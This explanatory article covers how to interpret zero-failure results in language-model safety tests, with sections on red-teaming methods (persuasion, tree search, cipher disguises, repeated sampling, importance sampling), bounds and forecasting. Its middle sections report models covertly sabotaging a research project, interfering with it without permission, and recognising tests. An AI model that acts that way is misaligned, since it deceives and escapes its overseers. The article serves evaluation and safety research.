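# When No Model Fails: Interpreting Harm Categories with Zero Observed Failures in Language Model Safety Tests

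## What can it mean when no tested model shows a harm?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can give harmful help, such as a script for a scam or a stranger's home address. Developers, government institutes and independent researchers test for this before and after a model's release. Some use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Others do red teaming, in which people or programs search for inputs that make a model fail. Testers usually sort the behaviour into harm categories, such as privacy violation or self-harm promotion, and publish a failure rate for each.

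Sometimes the rate in one harm category is zero for every model. A test outcome with no recorded instance of the harm is a null result. It may mean that the models are safe in that respect, but a weakness in one part of the test procedure can also produce a zero, however safe or unsafe the models are.

### The parts of a safety test

Franco (2026) red-teamed three Anthropic models in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. The prompts were 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, ranging from privacy to child safety.

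Franco had a second, attacking model, which did not refuse requests, reword each request before it went to the tested models. This is elicitation, which means deliberately trying to make a model show a behaviour or ability through any mix of prompts, tools, repeated sampling or further training. In the persuasion procedure, the attacking model rewrote each request once, for instance as a role play or an appeal to authority. In tree search, it wrote several versions, dropped those that made no progress and built on the rest. Franco also disguised each request in six fixed ways, such as with ciphers, which made 46,956 attempts per model, compared with 7,826 for persuasion.

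A judge, either a person or a model, then decides whether each response is harmful. In Franco's study, an automatic scorer flagged suspicious replies, and five models from five companies voted on them. A reply counted as a failure if at least four judged it harmful. The attack success rate is the number of confirmed failures divided by the number of attempts.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, states that a harm rate depends on the model together with the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the sampling and the threat model (the assumptions about who is attacking and to what end). Changing any of the others can therefore change the rate for the same model. In Franco's results, the model Fable 5 had no confirmed failures in privacy, cybersecurity or intellectual property under persuasion, but had six, four and three respectively under tree search, with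 the same requests and the same panel of judges.

Repeated sampling can move the rate much further than that. An earlier study sent 160 prompts once each to Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from Meta, and scored 31% of them as successes. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent the same unaltered prompts 50 times each, counted a prompt as a success if any of the 50 replies was harmful, and got 83%. Their judge differed from the earlier study's, and they set the model to answer more randomly, so the counting rule may not account for the whole gap. But if a prompt works with probability p on one try, it works at least once in K tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1% and K at 392, a number of tries taken from another published study, that probability is 98%.

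The prompts and the judge matter just as much. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten prompts that the earlier study had filed under prohibited political activities and found one whose answer would clearly break the policy, seven borderline cases and two harmless ones. They also worked through a case in which two systems each fail on half of all prompts and the judge is right 80% of the time about each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, the measured failure rates average 46% and 60%.

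Large public benchmarks are built the same way. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, has over 24,000 prompts per language, uses a group of evaluator models to judge responses, and gives a separate grade for each hazard. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" on it in ordinary use, but every model did worse when testers added jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get around a model's refusals.

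### Six ways to get the same zero

An invented benchmark has ten harm categories with 50 prompts in each. Eight models each answer every prompt once, which gives 4,000 responses, or 400 per category. The judge records some failures in each of nine categories but none in the 400 responses for the tenth, privacy violation.

| Possible explanation | How it could happen in the invented benchmark |
|---|---|
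| The models decline reliably | Every model refuses to track down a stranger's address, whatever the wording. |
| The models lack the ability | They would gladly supply the address, but they have no search tool and never learned it. |
| They fail too rarely for the sample | Each model gives in once in 1,000 replies, so a run of 400 comes up clean about two times in three. |
| The questions give no occasion for the harm | The prompts ask whether stalking is wrong, which a model can answer without exposing anybody. |
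| The judge missed it | A reply opens with an apology and then gives the address, and the judge files it as a refusal. |
| The models recognised the test | The victim is "Jane Doe of 123 Main Street", and the models take more care than they would with a real customer's request. |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. For example, the published figure could be 0 in 400 if three of the eight models refused, four lacked the ability, and the last failed once in a reply that the judge misread.

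They also call for different remedies, which is the practical reason to distinguish them. More prompts help if the failure is rare. If the prompts never invite the harm, ten thousand more like them will still produce zero failures, and the tighter statistical bound will apply only to the failure rate on prompts that don't invite the harm.

### Blanks, abstentions and rounding

Some apparent zeros are missing data. Franco never ran two of the four attack procedures against the newest model, Fable 5.1, and marks those entries as not run rather than as zeros. Franco did run one of the two, in which the attacker keeps revising a single prompt, against Fable 5, but a software bug stopped it partway and left five of the ten categories blank, including child safety. A reader who filled in the blanks with zeros would conclude that Fable 5 had no child safety failures under that procedure, even though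 tree search had produced 76 confirmed failures in the same category.

Rounding can mislead in a similar way. Against Fable 5, the fixed disguises have a success rate of 0.0% both in privacy and in the category that covers medical, legal and financial advice. The model never failed in privacy, but it failed three times in several thousand attempts in the advice category, so the count has to be reported with the percentage.

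A test can also run and yield no verdict. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) defines coverage as the share of scored items on which the judge returned any verdict, and does not treat an abstention as a finding of no harm. If the judge in the invented benchmark had abstained on 60 privacy responses, the correct entry would be 0 in 340. Empty replies are harder to interpret. Fable 5 returned nothing to about 44% of the persuasion and tree-search attempts. These replies stay in Franco's denominator, though an empty reply can never count as harmful. An empty reply is safe for the user, but it gives little idea of what the model does when it answers.

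### A zero for one model and a zero for all

Suppose now that the zero is a real one. It makes a great deal of difference whether other models failed the same test.

Fable 5's three zeros under persuasion were in privacy, cybersecurity and intellectual property, where the same procedure produced 6, 51 and 3 confirmed failures from Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The requests can therefore elicit these harms, and the judges can recognize them, so the questions and scoring are unlikely to explain Fable 5's zeros. The main remaining explanations are the model itself or a mismatch between the model and this style of persuasion. Tree search produced a few failures from Fable 5, so there must have been some mismatch.

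In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models 20 times each in a simulated AI company, where the model works on a research project that it objected to earlier. They counted cases of covert sabotage, in which the model secretly alters the work and presents it as sound. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in 11 of its 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one. The other ten models never did it in their combined 200 runs.

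Here, too, a failure by one model shows that the test can detect the harm in that model. How far this applies to other models is a matter of judgement. Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario by trying versions of it on a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they warn that a low rate in another model may only mean that they never found a version that would elicit the harm from it. Each model was also run only 20 times.

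Their count also depends heavily on how the category is defined. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are among the ten models with no covert sabotage, but they interfered with the project without permission in 13 and 11 of their 20 runs, respectively, and told the team they had done so. Neither model would have a zero under a category called "unauthorised interference".

When no model fails, evaluators may have no true example of the harm to check their grader against. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The researchers gave four models research tasks inside a simulated AI laboratory, with opportunities to sabotage safety work. An automatic grader flagged a small share of the runs. The researchers read a subset of those and judged every one a false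 alarm, so they confirmed no sabotage by any model. They add that the grader was hard to tune without a confirmed case.

Souly and colleagues call their result initial evidence against a tendency to sabotage, but they also list other possible explanations. A model might sabotage only when confident of escaping notice, or only in response to a trigger that nobody tried. The scenarios covered a limited range of research, and the models, when asked, could often tell that the sabotage scenarios were tests. Two of the four models also refused many of the tasks, so they produced no work to sabotage in those cases. The later finding about Gemini 3.1 Pro does not contradict this result, because that model was not among the four. It does show that a similar scenario can lead at least one model to sabotage covertly, which testing only the four could not have revealed.

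Testing a positive control, a model known to have the failure, can supply the missing evidence. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) uses copies of ordinary models altered so that they no longer refuse.

### Did not, would not, could not

An evaluator who runs the invented benchmark directly observes only that the judge recorded no privacy violation in 400 responses. If the judge is sound, the models *did not* commit one on those prompts in that run. People who read the result usually want to know something else, either that the models *would not* commit one or that they *could not*.

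Researchers distinguish propensity from capability. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes capability as what a system can do and propensity as what it tends to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a stricter definition from philosophy, in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Under that definition, a test that the model refuses does not measure its capability, because the model never tried.

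Two models in the invented benchmark could each score 0 in 50 for opposite reasons. The first has a search tool and could find the address in seconds, but declines. The second is willing to give the address but makes up a street. A clever jailbreak might get the first model to reveal the real address, while the second would do so once a developer connected a search tool. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that existing tests of propensity often confuse what a model is inclined to do with what it is able to do or with its refusal mechanisms. It adds that a single summary score shifts with the mix of situations in the test.

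Claims that a model is unable to produce a harm need the most care. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public bodies from nine countries and the European Union, warns in its best-practice guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that a prompt ill-suited to a model reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. This problem, called insufficient elicitation, occurs when an attempt is too weak or ill-suited to bring out a behaviour the model can show. For the same reason, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) holds that tests of observed behaviour can establish a lower bound on a system's abilities but never an upper bound. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) says of red teams that find nothing, quoting Carl Sagan, that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence.

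That line is too strong as a general rule. If a model gave out addresses in one reply out of ten, 400 clean replies would be extremely unlikely, so Kaur argues that a clean result is good evidence against failures that common. It is much weaker evidence about whether a model can do the harm at all. A capable model that fails on average once in 10,000 replies will get through 400 without a failure about 96% of the time, while a model without the ability will do so every time.

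## How high could the failure rate be when none was seen?

A model that fails only rarely will often produce 400 replies with no failure, so the simplest estimate of its failure rate, 0/400, is hard to believe. An upper bound is more useful. This is the highest failure rate still compatible with the observed count at a stated confidence level. The calculation assumes that the judge makes no mistakes and, initially, that the replies are independent, meaning the outcome of one gives no information about another.

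### From a clean run to an upper bound

Suppose a model fails on any one prompt with probability p. The probability that it has no failures on n independent prompts is (1 − p)^n. If p is 10%, the probability of no failures on 50 prompts is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so an evaluator who sees none can reject a failure rate of 10%. If p is 1%, the probability is about 60%, so seeing no failures gives no reason to reject that rate.

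The upper bound is the rate at which a clean run becomes too improbable to accept, and the usual cut-off is 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the exact one-sided 95% bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Fifty replies with no failures give an upper bound of 5.8% on the failure rate. For two larger benchmark sizes, Kaur calculates upper bounds of 0.57% (about one in 174) from 0 failures in 520 prompts and 0.14% (one in 701) from 0 failures in 2,100.

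A simple approximation for p needs no calculator. Taking natural logarithms turns the equation into n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is roughly 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) explained this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* For 50 trials the rule gives 6%, and the exact figure is 5.8%, but for 10 trials it gives 30%, and the exact figure is 26%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule for samples above 30. They were writing for surgeons, some of whom claimed zero deaths or even zero complications in their series of endoscopic operations.

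*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) repeats an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. In the first report on a new agent, none of 167 patients had the reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's risk, which is twelve times the known risk of the old one. With the old agent, a group of 167 patients would have no serious reactions about 78% of the time, so the report is no reason to think the new agent is safer.

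Bounds from the same count can differ a little because some researchers compute a two-sided interval, splitting the 5% between its two ends. The upper bound is then 1 − 0.025^(1/n), which for 0 in 400 is 0.92% instead of 0.75%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided version at 99% confidence on repeated replies to a single prompt. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and in the paper's example the model gave no harmful replies at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0, so a bound covers only the settings the evaluator tested.

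The 95% means that if the true rate is above the bound, a run with no failures happens less than 5% of the time. It is often misread as the probability that the true rate lies below the bound. The guarantee holds for a category chosen in advance, and it weakens when a reader picks out a category because it had no failures. If one model had a true failure rate of 6% in all ten categories of the invented benchmark, it would have a 37% chance of showing no failures in at least one of them, and the 5.8% bound there would be too low. Dividing the 5% among the ten categories corrects for this but raises the bound to about 10%.

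### Eight models, fifty prompts

In the invented benchmark, eight models gave 400 clean replies in the privacy category. If all 400 are independent, the bound is 0.75%, or about one in 134. This bounds the average failure rate of the eight models, so one of them could still be much worse. If seven never fail and the eighth fails 5% of the time, the average is about 0.6%, which is under the bound, and the eighth has an 8% chance of producing no failures on its 50 prompts. The other models' 350 replies don't rule this out, so the bound for any single model has to come from its own 50 replies, which give 5.8%.

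Even as a bound on the average, 0.75% may be too low, because every model answered the same 50 prompts. This doesn't matter if the evaluator only wants to know how these models behave on these prompts. But evaluators usually want to know about privacy requests in general, and the benchmark sampled only 50 of those. Suppose that 2% of all possible privacy prompts make all eight models fail and the rest make none fail. The true failure rate is then 2%, and 400 independent replies would contain no failures about once in 3,200 runs. The benchmark, however, would show no failures whenever its 50 prompts included none of that 2%, which would happen 36% of the time.

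Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The number of replies in each cluster is m (eight, one from each model to the same prompt), and ρ, the intra-cluster correlation, measures how alike those replies are. It is 0 if one model's failure on a prompt doesn't change the others' chances of failing, and 1 if all eight always fail or succeed together. Dividing the number of replies by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would carry as much information. With ρ at 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5, so the 400 replies carry about as much information as 89 independent ones, and the bound rises to 3.3%.

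| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Rough 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 400 | 0.75% |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 235 | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 89 | 3.3% |
| 1 | 8 | 50 | 5.8% |

These bounds are rough because, as Kaur points out, the design effect is an approximation for variances, and using an effective sample size in a formula for independent trials is a shortcut. A beta-binomial model handles the dependence directly by giving each prompt its own failure rate, drawn from a distribution. With ρ at 0.5, the bound from this model is about 2.2%. The shortcut is too pessimistic here, but both bounds are well above 0.75%.

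The prompts may also be related to one another. Benchmark writers often produce them from a modest number of templates, and Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per template and a ρ of 0.1, the effective sample is about 29% of the nominal one. If the 50 privacy prompts were ten questions in five wordings each, with ρ at 0.5, one model's 50 replies would provide as much information as about 17 independent ones, and the upper bound on its failure rate would rise from 5.8% to roughly 16%. The extreme case is adaptive testing, in which an attacker revises each attempt based on the model's earlier answers, and Kaur counts an expert's hundred successive attempts as a single trial.

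Sampling each prompt many times has the same problem. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) sampled 20 replies per prompt from Llama 3.1 8B, another small model from Meta, and found that a single reply matched the majority verdict for its prompt 92.5% of the time. The other 19 replies to a prompt therefore tend to get the same verdict as the first. This agreement rate is not an estimate of ρ, because a model that refused nearly everything would also have a high rate, even if its replies were uncorrelated.

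Evaluators can easily mix up prompts and replies when either can serve as the unit. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which covers 328 prompts with five replies each. In four cases, Anthropic judged a reply more harmful than a standard refusal. Four in 328 gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can produce such a reply. The failure rate per reply is what matters to users, but readers can't calculate it from the card because Anthropic did not publish how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful.

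### Choosing a correlation without any failures

The correction needs a value for ρ, which is hard to estimate when no failures were seen. Evaluators normally estimate it by comparing how much results vary between prompts with how much they vary within a prompt. When every result is zero, there is no variation to compare, and the calculation becomes zero divided by zero. If failures are very rare, 400 clean replies are almost equally likely whether the models fail independently or all together, so the count does not favour one value of ρ over another. Evaluators have to assume a value or take one from other data.

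Hasegawa, Pilotte and colleagues (2020), in *What does soil-transmitted helminth elimination look like?*, tested 682 children in five Japanese prefectures for intestinal worms and found no infections. They estimated ρ at 0.00068 using stool tests from 2010, when a few results were still positive. Even with well over a hundred children per prefecture, this gave a design effect of only 1.09. They multiplied the ordinary upper bound by it and reported a possible prevalence of 0 to 0.48%.

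For the invented benchmark, the obvious source for an estimate of the correlation is the nine categories in which models did fail. This works if models fail together on privacy prompts about as much as they do on other prompts, which the privacy results cannot confirm. There is no reason to expect a correlation as tiny as the one for the Japanese children, since a cleverly worded prompt could easily cause several models with similar training to fail.

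The US National Center for Health Statistics avoids the problem with a standard for zero counts, described in slides from the FCSM, a federal committee on statistical methods. Analysts compute the interval from the actual sample size and flag the estimate for an official, who may suppress it. The interval is simple to reproduce but may be too narrow, and the reader depends on the official to notice if it is.

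### How far a clean run should change an opinion

An upper bound doesn't show how much more plausible a low failure rate has become. To assess this, Kaur starts with the probability that a model with a given failure rate produces a clean run, and calls it false certification. The formula is again (1 − p)^n, with p now fixed in advance. On AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, a model that fails 1% of the time has a 0.5% chance of a clean run, while one that fails 0.1% of the time has a 59.4% chance. Even on 2,100 prompts, the size of the largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined, the model with the 0.1% rate has a 12.2% chance of a clean run.

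A clean run is evidence for a safer model only to the extent that a safer model is more likely to produce one. The likelihood ratio measures this as the probability of the result under the higher of two failure rates, divided by its probability under the lower one. For a clean run of n trials, the ratio is [(1 − p_high)/(1 − p_low)]^n. A ratio of 1 is no evidence for either rate, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence for the lower one.

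Kaur mostly compares a failure rate with half that rate, because a 50% reduction is the most common claim in safety reports. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% has a 59.4% chance of no failures on AdvBench, and one with a rate of 0.05% has a 77.1% chance, so the likelihood ratio is 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely should, after seeing no failures, lower the probability of the higher rate only slightly, from 50% to about 44%. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07, and the probability of the higher rate drops from 50% to 7%.

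Kaur also calculates how many independent clean replies are needed to show that the failure rate is below a given limit. A limit ten times lower requires about ten times as many replies.

| Higher failure rate | False certification below 5% | Odds of the higher rate cut by half | Odds cut tenfold | Odds cut a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
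| 0.01% | 29,956 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The right standard depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts with even odds. This regulator needs to cut the odds a hundredfold, which takes 915 prompts at a failure rate of 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

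Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as an illustrative limit on what is feasible. At that limit, a run with no failures cannot halve the odds of a failure rate below about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. Kaur argues that evaluators should stop asking for larger benchmarks in such categories and rely on other kinds of evidence. The limit is a judgement about cost, and it could rise as testing gets cheaper. Keeping the prompts independent is harder, since 100,000 prompts built from a few hundred templates could provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent ones.

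Winkler and colleagues show that a person's initial belief about a risk also strongly affects what they should conclude from a zero count. In the contrast agent example, they suppose that a doctor expects the new agent to carry about the same risk as the old one, 0.15%, and is 95% sure that the risk is below 0.75%. They express this belief as a probability distribution and update it on the 167 clean patients. The doctor should then expect a risk of 0.022% and be 95% sure that it is below 0.11%, whereas the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%.

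This is a sevenfold fall in the expected risk, based on a result that the old agent would produce 78% of the time. Most of the fall comes from the distribution that Winkler and colleagues chose, which puts about two thirds of its weight on risks below one in a million before any patient has received the agent. Starting with no opinion doesn't help much either, because several distributions that statisticians regard as neutral give 95% limits anywhere from nearly zero to 1.8% for the same 167 patients. A developer who trusts a model and a critic who doesn't could therefore draw very different conclusions from the same zero without either miscalculating.

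Winkler and colleagues also warn against using the upper bound as the best estimate. Smith's newborn daughter was the first child to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three for the test's false-positive rate put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%. A prior based on what experts knew about the test put it at 5.3%, so the cautious assumption about the test had made her risk look smaller.

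### When a clean run outweighs a failure

Whether one observed failure is stronger evidence than a clean run depends on the failure rates being compared, as Kaur shows. The likelihood ratio for exactly one failure in n prompts is (p_high/p_low) × [(1 − p_high)/(1 − p_low)]^(n − 1). On AdvBench, with rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 1.54, so one failure raises the odds of the higher rate by that factor. A clean run lowers them by a factor of 1.3, so the failure is the stronger evidence in this case.

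As the rates go up, a clean run becomes more surprising and so is stronger evidence. If the lower rate is half the higher one, the two results are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about 0.69/n, which Kaur calls the crossing rate. This rate is 0.13% for 520 prompts and about 1.4% for the 50 prompts that each model answered in the invented privacy category.

Kaur illustrates the region above the crossing rate with a failure rate of 1% on 520 prompts, where a clean run carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure (on a logarithmic scale). This is less striking than it sounds, because both results favour the lower rate, 0.5%. A model should fail about five times in 520 prompts at the 1% rate and two or three times at the 0.5% rate, so a single failure is more likely at the lower rate. Kaur acknowledges that this happens at any rate above 0.27%, which is twice the crossing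 rate. A clean run outweighs a failure that counts against the model only at rates between 0.13% and 0.27%. At 0.2%, for instance, the clean run lowers the odds of the higher rate by a factor of 1.7, and the failure raises them by a factor of 1.2.

The comparison also applies only to how often a model fails. A single reproducible failure is far stronger evidence about whether the model can cause the harm at all than a run with no failures.

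### Which failure rates to assume

This mathematics is not new, and Kaur describes it as elementary. The failure rates that go into it are the weaker point. Kaur takes them from published estimates, which are sparse for the most advanced models, and calls them "defensible rather than authoritative". The table of sample sizes gives the number of prompts an evaluator needs at each rate, but an evaluator who has seen no failures doesn't know which row applies. Some researchers try to extrapolate the rate of failures not yet seen, but doing so requires more information than a count of zero.

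The likelihood ratio also depends on which two rates are compared. On 520 clean prompts, the odds of a 1% failure rate fall by a factor of about 110 against a rate of 0.1%, 14 against 0.5%, and only 1.7 against 0.9%. An evaluator could make a clean run look impressive by choosing two rates that are far apart. But this has a limited effect for rare harms, since even against a model that never fails, 520 clean prompts lower the odds of a 0.1% failure rate by a factor of only 1.7. Kaur's pessimism about rare harms therefore doesn't depend on comparing each rate with its half.

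The optimistic half of Kaur's argument also holds, because the upper bound requires no assumed failure rate and no comparison. If 299 independent replies contain no failures, an evaluator can reject a failure rate of 1% at 95% confidence, at least for prompts like those in the test (Kaur found that two popular benchmarks differ measurably from ordinary users' prompts). Seven of the eight suites have at least that many prompts, although one of the seven is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge and contains no harmful requests to refuse. Comparing two models takes far more prompts. An evaluator needs about 3,679 per model for an 80% chance of detecting that one fails 1% of the time and the other 0.5%. AdvBench's 520 prompts give only a 22.6% chance.

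Kaur is right, then, that calling safety benchmarks worthless is an overcorrection, as long as an unsafe model would commit the harm at least once in 100 replies. But all 299 prompts have to be in the harm category that the claim is about. If AdvBench's 520 prompts were spread evenly over ten categories, seeing no failures in one category would give an upper bound of 5.6% on the failure rate there. The invented benchmark would need about six times as many privacy prompts before a run with no failures could rule out a 1% failure rate in any one of its models.

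## Can rare failures be predicted before one is observed?

A test that rules out a failure rate of 1% can still miss failures that are likely to occur once a model has millions of users. Suppose a model gives out a private address once in 100,000 requests. The probability of seeing at least one failure in 500 trials is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^500, or about 0.5%, but a million uses will produce ten failures on average. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives a more extreme case, in which one prompt in a hundred million gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts will probably contain no such prompt, while ten billion uses will contain about a hundred.

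Testing at that scale is too expensive, so several groups have tried to estimate the rate of a failure without waiting for it to happen.

### What a count of zero leaves out

A chatbot normally picks its words partly at random, so each prompt has its own probability of producing the harm, but a single reply shows only whether the harm happened that time. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, note that an ordinary sample can't distinguish a probability of 10^-10 from one of 10^-20, because the rare output will almost never appear in the sample in either case.

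Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how many failures a test can miss when it checks only one reply per request. They sent 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five small models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when they always took its most likely next word. When they sampled 10,000 replies per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

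Some of this increase may come from errors by the automatic judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests, even if the model never failed. The much lower figure for Olmo suggests that the judge makes fewer mistakes than that, at least on Olmo's replies.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these hidden probabilities to make forecasts. They measure the elicitation probability of every query in a test set, which is the probability that the query produces the harm. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), so they can calculate the probability of a specific harmful sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This works even if the model would write the sentence only once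 in a billion replies.

They then convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with unusually large values, implies that the upper ends of many distributions take one of three shapes. For the shape that Jones and colleagues assume, called Gumbel, the logarithm of S is nearly a straight line at high scores:

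log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. To forecast the worst query among n, it sets S to 1/n and solves for the score, ψ = −(log n + b)/a. It then converts that score back into a probability.

In a hypothetical test, 1,000 privacy prompts produced no violations. One prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^-6, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^-4. If the line is straight, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two thirds. One prompt in 10,000 would then have a probability above about 10^-2.7, one in 100,000 above 10^-1.8, and one in a million above 10^-1.2.

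| One prompt in | Has an elicitation probability above | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

The developer in this example has seen no failures, but should expect the worst of 100,000 prompts to produce a violation about once in every 60 tries. The same line also gives the share of queries above any chosen danger level. Jones and colleagues calculate the chance of at least one failure when a model answers each query once as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the chance that query i produces a failure. They found that this chance can be high even when no single query is likely to produce a failure.

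### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For two Claude models and their base versions, they used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude.

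About 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than forecasts that are too high, because they give developers false confidence. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

In this experiment, only one fixed sentence per substance counted as harmful, so the same instructions in other words did not. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any reply that contained a telltale keyword. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude. However, the replies they counted were common enough to appear in a sample of a few hundred, which left less room for error.

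Another test of the method covered behaviour that no user had asked for. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as avoiding shutdown, under thousands of different standing instructions from an imaginary developer. When none of the tested instructions had made the bad answer the more likely one, the method's forecast of that answer's highest probability was off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the bell curve.

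The method did worse in an independent test by Schwarzer and Niekum, who applied it to eleven open models using prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models.

They trace such errors to two assumptions. The first is that the line stays straight far beyond the scores used to fit it. If it bends, the forecast can be too high or too low. The second is that the test contains the kinds of prompts on which the model will do worst in deployment. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. A line fitted only to the ordinary prompts doesn't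 account for the attacks, so the forecast is too low.

Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model so that its scores follow the line more closely. This training cut the squared forecast error in the password experiment by a factor of about 60 and also lowered the worst risk. They have tried it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

### Making failures common and correcting for it

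In importance sampling, the evaluator draws inputs from a skewed distribution in which failures are common, then gives each failure less weight to correct for the skew. If the skew makes a certain kind of prompt 100,000 times as common as in normal use, each failure on such a prompt counts as 1/100,000 of a failure. A hundred such failures in 1,000 trials would then give an estimated rate of one in a million.

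Wu and Hilton compared this with a method that doesn't need to find a failure. They recorded a model's activations, the internal numbers from which it calculates its next word, on 65,536 random inputs. They split each input's activations into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent. This produced about 4.3 billion artificial sets of activations, and they counted how many would produce the output of interest.

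They tested both methods on transformers (the design behind modern language models) with only one to four layers. The rare event was a particular next token with a true probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they established by running about 4.3 billion random inputs. Importance sampling was the more accurate method, and both did better than ordinary sampling. These were toy conditions, though, because the output was a single token and the input tokens were drawn independently.

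In later work on the same small models, Parulekar and Liu's *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling often found no trigger for the rarest tokens and so returned an estimate of zero, which leaves the evaluator no better off. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such zeros using the known true probabilities, which an evaluator would not have in practice. The activation method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method, which moves towards the rare event in stages, was less biased but more erratic from token to token. An evaluator who fears underestimates most might still prefer the activation method.

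Angell and colleagues extended importance sampling to whole replies from larger models. They altered a model's activations to make harmful replies more likely, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each reply by how likely the original model was to write it. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, but it requires access to the model's internals.

The estimated probability of a harmful response can depend heavily on a prompt's wording. For Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, the estimate was about one in a million for a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but 19% for one ordinary rewording of it. A tiny probability for one prompt is therefore weak evidence about other wordings of the same request.

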